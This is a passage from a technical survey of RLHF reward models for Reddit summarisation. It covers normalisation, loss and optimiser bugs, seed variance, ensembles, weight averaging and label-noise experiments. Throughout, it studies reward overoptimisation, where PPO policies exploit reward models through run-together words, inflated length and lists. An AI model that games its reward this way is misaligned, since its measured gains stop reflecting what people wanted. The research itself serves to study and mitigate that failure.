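The tutorial calls this normalisation, but the formula only subtracts the same number from the score of every summary of a post, so the gaps between those scores don't change. A version from two weeks earlier, Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx*, prints the formula next to OpenAI's rule that the human summaries should average 0. OpenAI's rule needs one constant for the whole dataset, whereas the trlX formula subtracts a different one for each post, so every human summary scores exactly 0.

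Here are invented raw scores for two summaries of the two-jobs post and two of the flea post. The human-written summaries score 4.8 and −2.1, so OpenAI's rule would subtract their average, 1.35, from every score.

| | Raw score | One shift for all posts | Human summary's score subtracted | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two jobs, summary A | 5.4 | 4.05 | 0.6 | 1.45 |
| Two jobs, summary B | 4.6 | 3.25 | −0.2 | 1.24 |
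| Fleas, summary C | −2.0 | −3.35 | 0.1 | −0.54 |
| Fleas, summary D | −2.8 | −4.15 | −0.7 | −0.75 |
| Gap between A and B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.21 |
| Variance of the four scores | 13.85 | 13.85 | 0.22 | 1 |

Differences between the posts' average scores account for 13.69 of the raw variance of 13.85, and differences between summaries of the same post account for the other 0.16. Subtracting the human summary's score reduces the variance between posts to 0.06 and leaves the variance within posts unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation also reduces the total variance, but it shrinks both parts by the same factor, so 99% of what remains comes from differences between posts.

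The 0.06 is left over because people write better summaries of some posts than of others. If a score is the sum of a post's offset f(x) and a quality q(x, y), subtracting the reference summary's score gives q(x, y) − q(x, y_ref), which removes the offset but depends on the quality of one human summary. If the offsets are small and the human summaries vary widely in quality, the subtraction could raise the variance. Weights & Biases reports no run without the subtraction, so its benefit is unmeasured.

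The offsets between posts can cause high variance in the raw scores even when labelers agree perfectly, and this variance is easily mistaken for a symptom of noisy labels.

The subtraction probably mattered more for trlX than for OpenAI. The trlX value function started as a copy of the supervised model, which had never learned to score anything. If it predicted roughly 0 at first, raw scores would give both two-jobs summaries an advantage of about +5 and both flea summaries an advantage between −2 and −3. PPO's first updates would then reinforce even the worse two-jobs summary and discourage even the better flea summary. OpenAI's value function started as a copy of the reward model, so it already contained some information about the offsets.

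According to the tutorial, the KL penalty is used because reinforcement learning is noisy, especially at the beginning, and can lead the policy to produce text that the reward model can't score reliably. This noise comes from the learning process, and the tutorial doesn't connect it to disagreement between labelers. In the run it describes, the average reward rose while the ROUGE score fell below the supervised model's, as OpenAI had also found.

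Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) later reported in *trlX* that people preferred the PPO summaries to those of the supervised model more than 70% of the time, for policies of 6 billion and 20 billion parameters. In these runs the code did rescale the rewards, dividing them by a running standard deviation without subtracting the mean. Havrilla and colleagues write in the main text that this "significantly improves performance" but call it "a small boost" in the appendix, and they give no number in either place. They are more definite that batches of at least 128 samples made runs more alike, and that the KL coefficient was important for summarization, although they could relax it for dialogue.

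### A score at every token or only at the end

The trlX reward model differs from OpenAI's in its loss. It compares the two summaries at every position from the first token where they differ to the end of the longer one, and averages:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\sigma\big(r_t^{w} - r_t^{l}\big)$$

Here T is the number of positions, and $r_t^w$ and $r_t^l$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected summaries at position t. A comment in the printed code describes a loss on the last value only, but the code below it averages the loss over all positions. If the chosen summary begins with "Mom" and the rejected one with "My", the loss therefore also favors scoring "Mom" above "My", even though the person who gave the label had read both summaries to the end. Across thousands of pairs these effects mostly cancel, so the gaps at early positions should stay small. PPO receives only the score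 at the last token, which had one thirtieth of the weight in the loss for a 30-token comparison.

In Huang and colleagues' replication with Pythia, a family of open language models, the reward model's loss applies only to the token that marks the end of the text. At every other position the score is untrained and nearly always negative. In the example quoted earlier, the score two tokens before the end is −1.83. A bug that read the score at that position would lower the reward by about 2.5, more than the standard deviation of their smallest reward model's scores (1.66). Someone looking only at the rewards could easily mistake the bug for a very inaccurate reward model.

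Much of their advice is about keeping the end-of-text token present and in the right place. Padding tokens bring all texts in a batch to the same length, and programmers commonly reuse the end-of-text token as padding. Supervised training ignores padding, so it then also ignores the real end-of-text token, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues use a separate padding token instead.

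Some summaries still reach the limit of 53 tokens without ending. The reward model has no valid score for these, so the code assigns −1. This discourages unfinished summaries only once the policy's finished ones score above −1. On the normalised scores of 2019, −1 was one standard deviation below average. Huang and colleagues report that, for one post, a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave −3.4 to the supervised model's summary, −1.7 to the human's and +2.9 to a PPO policy's. An unfinished summary of this post would have scored higher than the first two. The final policies did learn to end their summaries, but anyone who shifts or rescales the reward has to reconsider this constant too.

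Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, has to be off. Otherwise the same policy gives the same token a different probability each time, which makes the KL estimate unreliable and means that the probability ratio PPO clips no longer starts at 1. The value function is initialized from the reward model, as it was in 2020. This helps it predict the final score, but it also starts with the reward model's negative outputs at earlier tokens, so it has to learn the values of those positions during PPO.

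### Four seeds, one set of labels

Huang and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each with four random seeds. They used one learning rate throughout, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good one at each stage. They released the failed runs along with the successful ones.

The reward models agreed with the labelers on 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9% of the validation pairs, from the smallest model to the largest. Agreement depended heavily on each label's confidence rating.

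| Labeler's rating | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.3% | 75.8% | 79.5% |
| 2 | 66.9% | 70.6% | 71.8% |
| 3 | 63.5% | 65.6% | 67.4% |
| 4 | 58.0% | 56.2% | 58.9% |
| 6 | 56.3% | 57.4% | 58.1% |
| 7 | 56.8% | 63.5% | 65.5% |
| 8 | 60.9% | 69.1% | 70.4% |
| 9 | 69.4% | 74.4% | 76.5% |

Huang and colleagues took a rating of 1 to mean very low confidence and were puzzled by the high accuracy at that rating. A simpler reading is that the scale has two sides, with 1 for a strong preference for one summary, 9 for a strong preference for the other, and the missing 5 for indifference. Accuracy would then be lowest for near-ties, as expected. A sevenfold increase in model size added 10 points of accuracy at a rating of 1 but only about one point at 4. If the scale is two-sided, this suggests that the labels on near-ties contain little that any reward model could learn.

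Accuracy also varied between batches of labels. The smallest model scored 50.8% on one batch, about the same as chance, and 77.1% on another. The largest scored 65.3% and 74.5% on the same two. The training pairs come from 47 combinations of summary sources and the validation pairs from 241, so low accuracy can result from unfamiliar summaries as well as doubtful labels. Huang and colleagues suspect that this difference also explains why the size of a reward gap was only a rough guide to how often the model was right.

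Across the four seeds, the same labels gave the 2.8-billion-parameter reward models nearly the same scale but an almost arbitrary zero point. The average validation score was 0.9, with a standard deviation of 2.4 between seeds, while the spread of scores within each model was 1.36 and varied by only 0.21. Huang and colleagues correct the zero point with OpenAI's single constant before PPO begins.

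### Win rates and two failed runs

With GPT-3.5 as the judge, summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy beat the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. The PPO summaries were longer than the supervised models', but they still won more often when Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length.

Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs overoptimized the reward model. Their KL reached about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. The policies had begun to run words together, ending one summary with "Opinionsandadvicewouldbegreatlyappreciated". At a KL coefficient of 0.05, the penalties were about 2.5 and 4.25. These runs still earned a higher total reward than the others, so the reward model must have overrated their text by more than enough to offset the penalties.

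The larger models learned from the same labels, and Huang and colleagues report no such run among them. The smallest reward models also agreed least with GPT-3.5, making the same choice on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% and 77% for the larger sizes. Label noise may still have contributed if small reward models are more sensitive to it. This comparison can't settle the question because the policy and the reward model increased in size together.

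Huang and colleagues also trained policies with and without reward whitening, which is the closest experiment here to a direct test of reward scaling on summaries. Whitening lowered the win rate and made the summaries shorter. Among summaries of similar length, the policies trained with and without whitening did about equally well.

They offer no reason for the shorter summaries, but the formula suggests one. This is the per-token whitening of the 2019 code, which keeps the mean:

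$$r'_t = \frac{r_t-\mu}{s} + \mu$$

Suppose every summary in a batch has 30 tokens and a final score of 3, and the KL penalties are negligible. The mean per-token reward μ is 0.1 and the standard deviation s is 0.54. An ordinary token, whose reward was 0, now gets −0.09, and each extra point of final score is worth 1.86. A summary with ten more tokens therefore has to score about 0.46 higher to break even. A small negative reward at every step favours ending early, as it did for the simulated walker. This holds only if the code gives no reward to the filler after a summary's end. In that case, an operation intended to adjust only the scale would also have changed what PPO was optimising, but nobody has tested whether this explains the result.

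### An optimiser that looks like bad data

In 2023, before the Pythia work, Huang and colleagues rebuilt OpenAI's 2019 code for the two style tasks and saw KL spikes, which they traced to the optimizer. To isolate its effect, they recorded the prompts, responses and rewards from a run of OpenAI's code, trained on these records with different versions of Adam, and measured the policy after two epochs.

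| | OpenAI's Adam (TensorFlow) | PyTorch's Adam | PyTorch, altered to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the starting policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
| Share of tokens clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

The number by which Adam divides each gradient includes a tiny constant ε, which prevents division by zero. PyTorch and TensorFlow add ε at different points in the calculation. With Adam's usual settings, the first step for a weight with gradient g and learning rate α is

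$$\text{PyTorch: } \alpha\,\frac{g}{g+\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{TensorFlow: } \alpha\,\frac{g}{g+32\,\varepsilon}$$

For g = 0.0001 and ε = 0.00001, PyTorch moves the weight by 0.91α on the first step and TensorFlow by 0.24α. The difference fades over the following steps, but by then the policy has moved. The effect was slight for the smallest GPT-2 but clear for the largest, GPT-2 XL, where both the scores and the KL spiked.

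An engineer who saw those spikes without the recorded data might well have blamed the reward model or its labels. Other mistakes produce similar symptoms. When sampling text, the code divides the network's outputs by a number called the temperature. Huang and colleagues left this division out of the probability calculation in an informal test, and KL rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

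They did not reproduce the 2019 summarization results. Training was brittle and slow, at almost four days per run. The reward went up, but the policy overfitted in some way, and they could not get it to copy sentences as OpenAI's policy had. They do not settle on a cause.

### Labels, scale and code in later runs

Researchers still use the Reddit data and the Pythia models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) uses them to study overoptimization, because win rates against fixed human summaries provide a consistent measure of it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) starts from a supervised model and a reward model of 2.8 billion parameters. PPO remains a common baseline. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) runs it on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with a standard library's default settings. In *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve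 alignment* (2025), GPT-4 preferred PPO's summaries to the supervised model's 70.4% of the time for Pythia and 68.4% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025), which used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia reward model for the Reddit task, reports the clearest case of a collapse caused by code. With low-precision numbers, the value function failed to fit and the policy could collapse. Storing numbers in 32 bits, as OpenAI had done in 2020, fixed the problem without changes to the labels or the reward model. Low precision doesn't always cause a collapse, since Huang and colleagues trained their Pythia policies with a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers.

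*Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) describes a PPO failure on different data in which reward scale may have played a part. A 1.3-billion-parameter model soon produced empty lines, random characters and unfinished words while its reward and KL shot up. The researchers then normalised the reward model's scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The spikes stopped, but learning became slow, which the researchers attribute to PPO's cautious updates, and the summaries did not improve. If the raw scores had a large spread, dividing by it would have strengthened the KL penalty relative to the reward, which could explain both the end of the spikes and the slow learning. In that case, a higher KL coefficient might have had the same effect.

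Neither the trlX reports nor the two replications by Huang and colleagues attribute a failed PPO run to disagreement between labelers. The dialogue experiments in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* come closest to such a diagnosis. The researchers trained a reward model on Anthropic's dialogues and saved it after one, two and three passes over the data. When the reward model overfitted or became too confident, the KL penalty lost its effect and the policy collapsed into repeating tokens that scored highly. They therefore used the version from the first pass, which had an accuracy of 72.1%. Extra passes widen the memorised gaps between the scores of preferred and rejected responses, which at a fixed KL coefficient acts much like multiplying the reward. This failure involves both labels and reward scale, but the versions of the reward model differed only in the number of passes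 over the same labels.

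## Reward models that match on test data and disagree on new summaries

Even when PPO runs smoothly, the reward can be unstable in that it depends on which copy of the reward model the engineers use. Two copies trained on the same labels with different random seeds can do equally well on test pairs but score the policy's new summaries differently. OpenAI's researchers allowed for this in 2020 by training each reward model with several seeds and keeping the best copy.

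Two reward models with the same test accuracy can still disagree on many pairs. If each matches 71.4% of the labels, they can disagree on anywhere from none of the pairs, when they make exactly the same mistakes, to 57.2% of them, when their mistakes never coincide.

This disagreement matters even though a PPO run normally uses only one reward model. Where the models disagree, the labels did not determine the score, and PPO can raise the reward by training the policy to produce text that its reward model overrates.

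### Twenty-five reward models from the same labels

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, separated the randomness of pretraining from that of fine-tuning. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the Reddit comparisons, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per size. The largest models matched 71.4% of the validation labels on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

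Before they could combine scores from different models, they had to deal with the offset that pairwise labels leave open. If each model adds its own constant to every summary of a post, the median or minimum of their scores means nothing. They therefore added a small term to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$L' = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big) + 0.01\,\big(r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l)\big)^2$$

The new term pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero. It does not restrict the gap between them, because raising one score and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the sum unchanged. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes such centring as crucial and often overlooked when researchers use the spread between models to measure uncertainty.

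In the first comparison, one reward model picked the best of n summaries from the supervised model, and the other reward models scored its pick. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter models.

| n | Picker's own score | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining | Same pick, same pretraining | Same pick, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
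| 2 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 85.9% | 78.1% |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 | 74.3% | 61.8% |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 43.3% | 26.2% |

A single random summary scored 0.67, and the best of n = 64 scored 2.21 higher according to the reward model that selected it. The gain was 89% as large when measured by models that shared that model's pretraining, and 76% as large when measured by models with different pretraining. Part of the falling agreement is harmless, since the two best summaries out of 64 may be almost equally good. The 24% shortfall is more serious because it shows how far the selecting model favoured summaries that only it overrated. Larger reward models did not eliminate the shortfall.

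Eisenstein and colleagues then ran PPO on a 770-million-parameter policy. Every 2,000 steps, they sampled five summaries for each validation post and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rankings grew less alike during training, most when the KL penalty was weak and the two models had different pretraining. The researchers attribute this to the policy moving away from the text the reward models were trained on. The rankings may also grow less alike because a policy's five summaries become more similar as PPO proceeds, which makes them harder to rank.

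### Combining five scores

An ensemble scores each summary with several reward models and combines the results. How much this helps depends on how similar the models' errors are. If each model's error has variance v and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average of M scores has variance

$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

Averaging five models leaves 36% of the original variance when their correlation is 0.2 and 84% when it is 0.8. Adding more models cannot reduce the variance below ρv.

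The best-of-64 results fit this pattern. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the summaries chosen by a single model beat a supervised summary 85.3% of the time. Averaging five models that differed only in fine-tuning seed raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90.0%. Taking the minimum of the five scores is more cautious, since one low score can rule out a summary, but it did slightly worse, at 86.8% and 88.3% respectively. With the smallest reward models, the minimum did slightly better than the average.

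Eisenstein and colleagues ran PPO with different KL coefficients and scored the resulting summaries with a larger reward model, which matched 79.5% of the validation labels.

| Reward used in PPO | β = 0.1 | β = 0.03 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220M, single model | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| 220M, average, same pretraining | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| 220M, average, different pretraining | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |
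| 770M, single model | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| 770M, average, same pretraining | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| 770M, average, different pretraining | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| 3B, single model | 0.79 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| 3B, average, same pretraining | 1.07 | 2.09 | 2.36 |
| 3B, average, different pretraining | 0.96 | 2.00 | 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, loosening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 made the summaries worse in every row. Averaging reduced the overoptimization but did not prevent it. At 3 billion parameters and these coefficients, different pretraining helped hardly more than different fine-tuning seeds.

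Averaging also gives the reward a smaller spread than a single model's scores, because the models' scores partly cancel where they disagree. The same KL coefficient then restrains the policy more, so when runs are compared at equal coefficients, an effect of reward scaling could look like a benefit of the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues also plotted quality against KL, which largely removes this problem, and ensembles whose models had different pretraining still performed better.

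The larger reward model evaluates the other models leniently because it was trained on the same labels. When PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those labels, was used to compare the summaries instead, its comparisons showed quality falling as KL rose in more of the runs.

### Errors that every model shares

Ensembles did not prevent PPO from producing patterns that all five models rewarded. PPO against an ensemble doubled both the length of the Reddit summaries and the length of the longest stretch of text they shared with the post. In the labeled comparisons, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones. On a dialogue task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained a list, but roughly 50% of responses did after PPO.

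Scoring summaries conservatively when reward models disagree does not help here, as an invented example shows. Suppose five reward models add 0.04, 0.045, 0.05, 0.055 and 0.06 to the score for each extra word. On labeled pairs that differ by five words, the effect is at most 0.3. A policy that adds 50 words gains 2.5 under the average of the five scores, 2.0 under the minimum, and 2.1 under the average minus one standard deviation. The disagreement grows with length, but the shared reward for length grows much faster in absolute terms, so all three ways of combining the scores favour longer summaries.

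Eisenstein and colleagues offer a similar explanation. The reward models in an ensemble tend to disagree about inputs close to the boundary between good and bad, but they can all agree on a wrong score for text unlike anything in the training data.

### Averaging weights

Running five reward models during reinforcement learning takes five times the memory and computation of one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, merged several reward models into one network instead. The method has three steps:

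1. Start every reward model from the same pretrained language model, with an identical output layer.
2. Fine-tune M copies on the same preference labels, with a different data order and slightly different learning rates and dropout for each. Ramé and colleagues also started some copies from earlier checkpoints of the supervised model.
3. Average the M sets of weights, number by number, and use the resulting network as the reward model.

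Averaging the weights of two arbitrary networks usually produces nonsense, because weights in the same position can do different jobs. It works here because shared pretraining keeps the fine-tuned copies close enough together. The method therefore cannot combine models with different pretraining, the kind of diversity that helped most in the best-of-64 test. Other researchers have looked for ensembles that use fewer resources, and *UMM-RM* (2025) cites work in which models that differ in small sets of added weights were harder to exploit than models that differ only in their output layers.

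### A quarter of the labels swapped

Ramé and colleagues trained reward models on OpenAI's Reddit summaries, using preference labels from a large language model. For one test they swapped 25% of the training labels, trained two reward models, and compared the average of their weights with the average of their scores. Matching a swapped label means that the model has learned the error. The averaged weights matched fewer swapped labels than the averaged scores did, with plotted accuracies around 45% to 49%. The averaged weights were also slightly less accurate on the correct training labels. They were more accurate on summaries from unfamiliar models, though only by about a point.

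The reward models matched about 77% of the validation labels, so a model that had memorised none of the swapped labels should match about 23% of them. By this rough estimate, a model that matched 47% would have memorised about three in ten. Training encouraged this memorisation because it ran for 10,000 steps of 128 comparisons, which is more than ten passes over the data. OpenAI made only one pass, so averaging has less memorisation to remove.

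To explain the difference, Ramé and colleagues use a simplified reward model with two parts. One part detects features of a summary, and the other gives each detected feature a weight in the score. Suppose a training run learns feature j with probability $p_j$, and that a feature it fails to learn is missing from both parts. Averaging the scores of many runs gives the feature an influence of $p_j$. When the weights are averaged first, the detector from one run also gets multiplied by the output weight from another, and that product is zero unless both runs learned the feature. Of the M² products, M pair a run with itself, so the expected influence is

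$$\frac{1}{M}\,p_j + \left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)p_j^2 \;\longrightarrow\; p_j^2 \quad \text{as } M \text{ grows}$$

*WARM* gives the result in the limit as M goes to infinity, and the formula for a finite M follows from the same assumptions. Suppose 90% of runs learn to reward accuracy, while 10% memorise an odd word that happens to predict a swapped label.

| Method | Influence of accuracy | Influence of the odd word | Ratio |
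|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged scores | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 |
| Averaged weights, M = 2 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 16 |
| Averaged weights, M = 6 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 33 |
| Averaged weights, M = 10 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 43 |
| Averaged weights, no limit on M | 0.81 | 0.01 | 81 |

By the same arithmetic, weight averaging does not weaken a preference for length that every run learns, because p = 1. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Averaging would also suppress a sound but subtle criterion that only a few runs learn.

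### Reward curves and win rates

For reinforcement learning, Ramé and colleagues used a modified version of REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO, with a value function to reduce the noise in its updates. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how noisy labels would affect PPO's clipping or critic. They tracked the quality of the summaries separately with a larger reward model.

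That separate score rose at first and later collapsed, which is overoptimization. With clean labels, averaging the weights of more reward models raised the peak and delayed the decline, but going from six models to ten delayed the decline further and did not raise the peak. An ensemble that averaged scores did worse than weight averaging, although resource limits meant that ensemble was tested with only two models.

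Weight averaging also helped when a quarter of the labels were swapped. These runs used a KL coefficient of 0.01, while the clean runs used 0.003, so differences between the two sets of runs cannot be attributed to the swapped labels alone. Methods can still be compared fairly within each setting.

In the best-known result, a policy trained with six averaged reward models had a 79.4% win rate against one trained with the best single model. Its win rate against the supervised model was 99.8%. Both figures come from runs with clean labels, and the language model that supplied those labels also judged the comparisons. The figures therefore measure how well the policy satisfies that judge and don't measure resistance to label noise.

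Ramé and colleagues also suggest that weight averaging stabilises the policy's updates by making the reward smoother, so that small changes in wording cause smaller jumps in score. They support this idea with research on other kinds of reinforcement learning. The reward curves cannot confirm it, because a more accurate reward could also delay overoptimization.

### Similar questions with different answers

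*The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests reward models on pairs of prompts that look alike but need different answers. One prompt asks for the three primary colours in subtractive colour models, and its partner asks about additive ones. The reward model should score "cyan, magenta, and yellow" above "red, green, and blue" for the first prompt. The paper calls a model that fails such tests inconsistent, which is a separate problem from inconsistent labels.

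Reward models with 7 billion parameters, trained on four datasets, had an average accuracy of 53.6%, where chance is 50%. A majority vote of three of the researchers reached 82.8% on a sample of 100 examples. On news summaries the reward model scored 47.7%, so it could not reliably tell an article's own summary from that of a similar article. Yet the reward models matched 75.6% of the labels on ordinary test pairs. Both responses in an ordinary pair usually address the right prompt, so a model can do well there by judging style and general quality.

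A second test kept the response fixed and measured how often the reward model scored it higher with its own prompt than with the similar one. Accuracy was 49.4%. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because the labels don't determine the reward offsets between prompts, so even a reward model trained on perfect labels could fail the test.

Shen and colleagues tested whether the problem carried over to the policy by training two policies with PPO on questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. One used an ordinary reward model, and the other used a reward model also trained on contrasting prompts. Training on contrasting prompts raised the reward model's accuracy on the first test to 64.2%, averaged over the datasets, but raised its accuracy on ordinary pairs by only a point.

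| Reward model used for PPO | Usefulness | Relevance | Factuality | GPT-4 score, one turn | GPT-4 score, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.9% | 92.4% | 49.1% | 3.44 | 2.39 |
| Trained on contrasting prompts | 57.8% | 92.2% | 50.0% | 3.89 | 3.18 |

Human raters supplied the percentages, and GPT-4 scored a separate set of questions out of 10. The gain in usefulness was statistically significant, while relevance and factuality barely changed. The comparison involves only two policies, and the better reward model was trained on extra examples of a kind absent from the other's training data. The comparison shows that reward models can differ in ways that affect the policy but don't show up in an ordinary test score. However, the experiment did not involve label noise.

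### Rankings that flip with the wording

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives a formal definition of a related fault. Suppose people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$, and a rewording turns these into $\tilde y_w$ and $\tilde y_l$ without changing their substance or people's preference. The reward model is unstable on that pair if some such rewording makes

$$r(x,y_w) > r(x,y_l) \quad\text{but}\quad r(x,\tilde y_w) < r(x,\tilde y_l)$$

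The full definition also allows changes to the prompt. In one example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. One response suggests breathing exercises instead of alcohol, and the other expresses happiness that the user enjoys drinking. The reward model scores the first response higher, but after both responses are paraphrased, it scores the second higher.

The researchers searched for such paraphrases, starting only with pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly. They located the words that most affected each score, had GPT-4o replace them with words of similar meaning, and repeated this until the ranking flipped. The test therefore shows that strong recent reward models have this weakness, but not how often an ordinary rewording would expose it. When two scores are nearly equal, a slight change can reverse their order, so a flip on such a pair has little practical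 importance.

In another test, they appended "Warning: This response may be harmful or misleading" to the better response and a reassuring sentence to the worse one. This change less clearly preserves meaning, since a reader might reasonably take the warning into account.

To repair the rankings, the researchers trained a small correction that adjusts the score according to the reward model's internal activity. On Anthropic's dialogues, it restored 81.3% of the rankings that added sentences had flipped in an 8-billion-parameter model, but only 20.5% of those that paraphrases had flipped. They did not train a policy. PPO also searches for wordings that score well, so a policy could still learn to exploit a weakness that rarely affects ordinary text. It would have to find the wording by trial and error, however, and the KL penalty would discourage the change.

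### Noise, data or seed

It is tempting to take disagreement between reward models as a sign of noisy labels. For a new summary, however, a reward model's score r depends on three things: the pairs D that the researchers collected, the labels L that people gave them, and the seed s of the training run. The variance of the score splits accordingly:

$$\text{Var}(r) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_D\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid D]}_{\text{choice of pairs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\,\text{Var}_L\big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid D,L]\mid D\big)}_{\text{luck of the labels}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D,L}\,\text{Var}_s(r\mid D,L)}_{\text{seed}}$$

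Eisenstein and colleagues trained all 25 of their models at a given size on the same pairs with the same labels, so the disagreement among those models measures only the last term. That term can be large. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that when ten reward models trained on identical data scored the same response, the variance of their scores was between 3 and 14, which constant offsets between models could not explain.

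The random seeds used in pretraining and fine-tuning both affect how often reward models disagree. When choosing between two summaries, 3-billion-parameter models disagreed 21.9% of the time if both seeds differed and 14.1% if only the fine-tuning seed did. Changing only the fine-tuning seed produced almost two thirds as much disagreement as changing both, and about half as much in smaller models.

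Different random seeds can make reward models disagree even when no humans label the data. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), two reward models trained on a gold reward model's preferences scored responses differently, although only their seeds differed. On ordinary samples, their disagreement was almost uncorrelated with response quality (−0.05). Only unusually strong disagreement was a useful warning of a bad response.

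Label noise could still increase the seed term indirectly, because different runs may memorise the same swapped label using different details. To measure this, researchers could train several seeds on clean labels and several more on noisy ones. They would need to compare the spread of scores relative to the typical reward gap, since noise also shrinks the gaps.

Eisenstein and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter models disagreed with 28.6% of the Reddit validation labels, while the larger model used as the judge disagreed with only 20.5%. At least 8 points of the smaller models' error must therefore come from something other than label noise, such as their size or pretraining. The remaining 20.5% may include both noise and errors that a better model would avoid.

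The effect of too little data is harder to isolate. Eisenstein and colleagues recount an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers trained two reward models on separate halves of the preference data and used one for reinforcement learning. Both models' scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. The halves contained different pairs with different labels, so the experiment mixes the effects of the first two terms of the formula, and probably of the seed.

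Low disagreement between models doesn't prove that the labels are clean, since several models can learn the same error. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) separates uncertainty caused by contradictory labels from uncertainty about unfamiliar text, and reports that two existing methods tracked deliberately reversed labels poorly.

Collecting more labels for the same pairs reduces the variance from label noise, and averaging several training runs reduces the variance from the random seed. Neither provides information about kinds of text that the pairs do not cover. For that, researchers need new comparisons of the policy's current outputs.

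## Flipping labels on purpose: how much noise PPO tolerates

Later researchers deliberately flipped a share of the labels to test the effect of label noise on its own, which OpenAI's summarization studies had never done. In their experiments, overoptimization occurred more readily with wrong labels, although it also occurred when every label was right.

### A reward model in place of people

Checking a policy against human judgement throughout a PPO run takes a great many labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised against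 them with PPO or best-of-n sampling while tracking the gold reward. Because KL behaves like a squared distance, they measured how far a policy had moved by d = √KL. The gold reward followed two curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants a and b come from fitting the curves to the runs. The PPO curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where its slope is zero. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold reward peaks at a KL of 20 and returns to its starting level at a KL of 148. Raising b to 0.5 moves the peak to a KL of 7.4. Gao and colleagues found that b falls steadily as the reward model gets larger.

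The gold model's labels were always consistent, but the gold reward still rose and then fell. Most of these PPO runs had no KL penalty. Adding one did not change the gold reward a policy reached at a given KL, so it worked much like stopping the run early. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the same rise and fall appears in methods that train the policy directly on preferences without a reward model.

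### A quarter of the labels flipped

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt this design with open models and added label noise in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback. This model labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and the researchers either kept all the labels or flipped 25% of them.

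They chose 25% because human labelers often disagree about that much. But if two labelers each make independent errors on 25% of pairs, they disagree on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of them, so a 25% disagreement rate implies a lower error rate. The flipped dataset was probably noisier than OpenAI's summarization data, in which only about 17% of the labels were wrong by the earlier estimate.

With one reward model trained on the flipped labels, PPO needed a KL coefficient of 0.2 to avoid overoptimization, and this much restraint clearly lowered the final gold reward. The alternative was an ensemble of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The researchers used either the lowest of the five scores or the average with a deduction for disagreement:

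$$R(x,y) = \bar r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(r_i(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2$$

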